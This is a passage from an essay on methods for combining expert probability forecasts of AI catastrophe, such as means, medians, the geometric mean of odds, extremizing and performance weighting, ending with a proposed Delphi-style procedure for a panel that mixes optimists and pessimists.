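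The post also points out that when the probabilities of separate outcomes are each pooled by the geometric mean of odds, the results may not add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three things must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives each outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%.

Combining the whole list of outcomes at once and rescaling the results makes the probabilities add up to 100%, but the results can depend on how the outcomes are grouped. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, one forecaster gives three outcomes 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. The combined figures are 75%, 15% and 10%. If the organizers had merged the last two outcomes before asking, the first outcome would have come out at 68%. The mean of the two forecasts for the first outcome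 is 67.5% either way. With the rescaling method, a panel that asks separately about misuse, accidents and misaligned AI could arrive at a different total risk from one that asks a single question.

Despite these problems, the geometric mean has tended to do slightly better on questions with known answers. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily, it had a Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean. But more than a third of such questions resolve yes, so these scores are weak evidence about which method is best for very unlikely events.

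### Which average suits a decision?

Suppose a safety measure would remove the risk completely and would cost 5% as much as the catastrophe. It is worth buying if the probability of catastrophe is above 5%. Tammet and colleagues use the same rule to decide when a person should check an AI system's answer. The measure is worth buying if the probability is the mean estimate of 10.1%, but not if it is the geometric mean of 1.7%.

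If each camp has an even chance of being right, the expected loss without the measure is the arithmetic mean of 20% and 0.12%, or about 10%, of the loss the catastrophe would cause. The arithmetic mean suits this calculation because expected loss is proportional to probability. It can't fall below 10% here, however low the skeptics' estimate is.

This also makes the mean easy to inflate. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagined asking ten people about the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten, so the mean is about one in 100 and tickets look worth buying. Another commenter replied that sometimes the tenth person is the only one who has looked up the answer. You can't tell from the estimates alone whether that is the case.

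Tammet and colleagues also prove that for any two estimates, the mean and the geometric mean of odds fall on the same side of 50%. A test that counts only how often a forecast was on the right side of 50% therefore can't show which method is better. Decisions about AI catastrophe depend on much lower probabilities, where the two methods can give very different results.

The two averages differ less when the estimates are less extreme. The 2023 participants also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The group medians were 32% and 1%, which give 16.5% using the arithmetic mean and 6.4% using the geometric mean of odds. The first result is 2.6 times the second, compared with almost 6 times for existential catastrophe. A panel can make its conclusions depend less on the formula by also asking about this sort of outcome.

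### The guest list decides the answer

The skeptics' final estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, and the concerned group's from 2.4% to 55%. Because each group had 11 people and their estimates didn't overlap, the median of all 22 is 2.2%, halfway between the highest skeptic's estimate and the lowest concerned participant's. One more concerned participant would have raised the median to 2.4%, and one more skeptic would have lowered it to 2%. Adding more people to the same group would move the median further into that group's range.

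The table shows what happens to all three averages if the organizers invite five more people who give their own group's median estimate, or leave out the two lowest forecasts.

| Panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual 22 participants | 12% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Five more concerned participants at 20% | 13% | 10% | 2.1% |
| Five more skeptics at 0.12% | 10% | 1% | 0.8% |
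| Without the two skeptics at one in a million | 13% | 5.7% | 3.0% |

The median is usually a safe choice because a few extreme answers can't move it far. But when a panel is split into two camps, the median depends more than the other two methods on how many people are in each camp, because hardly any estimates are near the middle. The 2.2% median therefore mostly reflects whom the organizers invited.

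A better approach is to combine the estimates within each group first, and then combine the groups using stated weights, which readers can replace with their own. Adding five typical members to a group would then leave the combined estimate unchanged. Equal weights give 10.1%, giving the skeptics 75% of the weight yields 5.1%, and giving them 90% yields 2.1%.

Organizers still have to decide who belongs in which group, and sorting people by temperament rather than belief makes it harder to arrange the result in advance. Organizers can divide people by their scores on the Life Orientation Test without knowing what anyone thinks about AI. But giving optimists and pessimists equal weight would address only the part of the disagreement that comes from temperament, which may be small.

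### When to push the combined estimate further

Extremizing tries to correct the underconfidence that averaging causes when forecasters hold different evidence. It raises the combined odds to a power $\gamma$ greater than 1:

$$o_{\text{combined}} = \left(\sqrt[N]{o_1 o_2 \cdots o_N}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

For two people whose independent clues each justify 80%, $\gamma = 2$ gives the correct 94%.

The best power depends on how people turn evidence into numbers. Tammet and colleagues show that for two people with independent evidence and a starting point of 50%, the best power is 2 if both are calibrated, 1 if both report log odds twice as large as they should, and two-thirds if both report log odds three times as large as they should. In the last case, the combined estimate should move toward 50%, which *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) calls anti-extremizing.

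Extremizing has improved scores in forecasting tournaments. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that when forecasters have different amounts of information, extremizing a combined forecast slightly is more likely to improve it than to worsen it, though extremizing isn't guaranteed to help. Extremizing by a large amount is riskier. On the Metaculus questions, a power of 2.5 slightly improved the geometric mean's Brier score, from 0.116 to 0.115, but worsened its average logarithmic penalty, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely, from 0.370 to 0.386.

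The formula can give absurd results for AI risk. Applying a power of 2 to the two groups' medians lowers the combined estimate from 1.7% to 0.03%, a quarter of the skeptics' median. The formula moves estimates away from 50%, and all but one of the 22 participants gave estimates below 50%. It therefore counts their shared belief that a catastrophe is unlikely as extra evidence of safety.

*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that the push should be away from the prior probability, which is what people believed before they saw their separate evidence. With $\gamma = 2$ and two people, this means multiplying their odds and dividing by the prior odds. The result depends heavily on the prior.

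| Shared prior | Combined estimate from 20% and 0.12% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.27% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 23% |

If everyone started with an estimate of 0.1%, the skeptics have found almost no evidence either way and the concerned group has found strong evidence of danger, so the combined estimate is higher than 20%. If everyone started at 50% instead, both groups have found evidence of safety.

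On Metaculus, about 36% of 899 resolved questions had the answer "yes". Pushing estimates away from 36% gave a Brier score of 0.106, slightly better than the 0.111 from pushing them away from 50%, although nobody could have known the exact 36% figure in advance. There is no such record for AI catastrophe, and the two camps probably started from different priors anyway.

The calculations in the table also assume that the two groups' evidence is independent, which can't be true after eight weeks of shared reading and argument, so a panel on AI risk shouldn't extremize.

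One reason for extremizing is that random errors push an average of probabilities toward 50%. According to *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014), this doesn't happen to the median. Taking the median within each group is therefore a safer remedy for this problem than extremizing, and it doesn't require choosing a power.

### Can a panel find out whom to trust?

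The methods described so far treat every member of a group alike. Satopää and colleagues contrast such one-size-fits-all methods with customized ones like weighted averaging, which need data on past performance.

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for weighting experts by performance. Experts first answer test questions from their own field, giving a range for each answer. Only the organizers know the correct answers. Experts get more weight if the truth falls inside their ranges about as often as they said it would, and if their ranges are narrow. Those who do badly enough get no weight. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 studies that had used it. They calculated weights from some of the test questions and scored the weighted forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies.

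A panel on AI risk could weight its members by their scores on test questions about recent AI developments. The questions would be useful for identifying people who are careless with probabilities. But accuracy on short-range questions was unrelated to beliefs about existential risk in the XPT, so good scores wouldn't show which camp to believe about 2100. If all the questions were about how fast AI has improved, people who expected fast progress would get more weight, regardless of how well they understood its dangers.

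The "surprisingly popular" method, which Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published in 2017, needs no record of people's past accuracy. People give their own answer and predict what others will say, and the method picks the answer that turns out to be more popular than they predicted. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect many others to get it wrong. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted, so the method picks it. Across 490 questions, the method made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

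Asa Palley and Jack Soll later adapted the idea to numerical estimates. Their simplest version subtracts the average prediction of others' estimates from the average estimate, then adds the difference to the average estimate. If panelists give an average risk of 5% but expect others to average 8%, the adjusted estimate is 2%. They reason that people rely on widely shared information when guessing what others think, so the difference reveals what people know privately.

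I wouldn't use this method for AI risk. In the XPT, the people who believed most strongly in the danger overestimated other people's forecasts, which would push the adjusted figure down even if their own estimates were right. The method also works best when a minority knows the answer and knows that the majority doesn't, but on AI risk, members of both camps can believe they are that minority. Reciprocal scoring uses the same predictions to reward people, so a panel that has already collected them for that purpose could report the adjusted figure as a curiosity.

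Organizers could also correct each person's measured bias before combining the estimates. Brandon Turner and colleagues (2014) tested this on forecasts of current events. Applying one correction to everyone's estimates and then averaging the log odds improved the Brier score by 27% over a simple average. Letting the correction vary by person raised the improvement only to 28%.

Such corrections don't transfer well to very small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster has been giving 20% to AI developments that happen 40% of the time, and now gives a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe. Adding the missing 20 percentage points raises that to 20.12%. Multiplying the odds by the factor that turns 20% into 40% raises it to only 0.32%. The forecaster's record fits both corrections equally well, and it covers AI progress rather than risk.

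Giving more weight to recent forecasts is much simpler than any of these methods and may help more. On the Metaculus questions, it improved the geometric mean's Brier score from 0.130 to 0.116, a bigger gain than switching from the mean to the geometric mean. A panel can get much of this benefit by having everyone update their estimates in the same week.

### One number or both camps?

People who want a single figure have a good argument. A government needs one to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost, and a funder needs one to compare the risk from AI with the risk from pandemics. If a panel publishes only 20% and 0.12%, readers may pick whichever they already believed.

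Sarma and colleagues argue instead, in their RAND report, that structured disagreement is more important than consensus. Policymakers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values, and an average hides this. They recommend using forecasts to build scenarios and preparing for those scenarios without waiting for agreement on the odds, as defense planners do for a war or a terrorist attack. They also note that putting the chance of an event at 20% does little to show whether a given policy would change that chance.

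The 2023 figures support their point that an average hides disagreement. Half the panel said 2% or less, and ten of the other 11 said at least 9%. Someone who reads only that the median was 2.2% will probably imagine a group of mildly worried people.

Knowing about the split can also change what is worth doing, because a single figure of 10% doesn't show how much it would be worth to find out which side is right. If all the panelists said 10%, a government should buy the measure that costs 5% as much as the catastrophe. If the panel is split between 20% and 0.12%, and each side has an even chance of being right, the government should still buy it if it has to decide today. If it could first find out which side is right, it would pay the 5% only half the time and accept a 0.12% risk the other half, for an expected cost of about 2.6%. Research that settled the question would therefore be worth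 up to 2.4% of the cost of the catastrophe, which is an enormous amount for an existential catastrophe.

Averaging too early can also distort later calculations. If one camp thinks the risk is 1% a year and the other thinks it is 0.01%, the average is about 0.5% a year, which implies a 60% chance of surviving a century. But the camps' own figures imply chances of 37% and 99%, which average 68%. The results differ because each safe year is evidence for the more hopeful camp's estimate, and a fixed average rate doesn't account for that evidence.

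A panel should publish both groups' estimates and the reasons for them, along with a combined figure for people who need one. For expected-loss calculations, that figure should be the weighted mean of the groups' estimates, with the weights stated.

### A procedure for a mixed panel

Nobody has yet run a panel on AI risk that balances optimists with pessimists. The core of the procedure below comes from the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. In that method, experts answer privately, see each other's reasons and answer again.

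1. Publish the rules for inviting people before anyone gives a forecast. Recruit optimists and pessimists within each profession, so that a difference in temperament isn't really a difference between, say, economists and safety researchers.

2. Give everyone the Life Orientation Test before any discussion of AI. Record their profession, forecasting record, reading on AI safety and existing view of the risk separately. If the link between optimism and estimates of risk is as weak as a correlation of 0.15, the organizers will need about 350 people for an 80% chance of detecting it, so small panels should use the same questions and pool their data.

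3. Fix the wording, including the threshold for a catastrophe and the end date. Ask about at least one outcome less extreme than extinction. Randomly assign half the panel to answer in percentages and half in the form "1 in X", to see how much the format matters.

4. Collect private estimates and reasons before anyone sees another person's answer. Include some questions on AI that will resolve within a year or two. These can show whether optimists and pessimists really do err in opposite directions, which a question about 2100 can't.

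5. Exchange the reasons without names, along with a summary of the best arguments on each side. Have people from opposite camps talk in pairs, and ask each to explain the other's view until the other person accepts the explanation.

6. Have everyone revise their estimates privately in the same week and say what changed their mind. Keep the original estimates, and record who dropped out.

7. Publish every estimate without names, from before and after the discussion. Give the median for optimists and pessimists, and separately for skeptics and concerned people and for each profession. Then give the combined estimate as a mean, a median and a geometric mean of odds, and show how each changes when one group gets more weight. If the answers run from 1% to 12%, as they did for the 22 people in 2023, the panel should publish that whole range.
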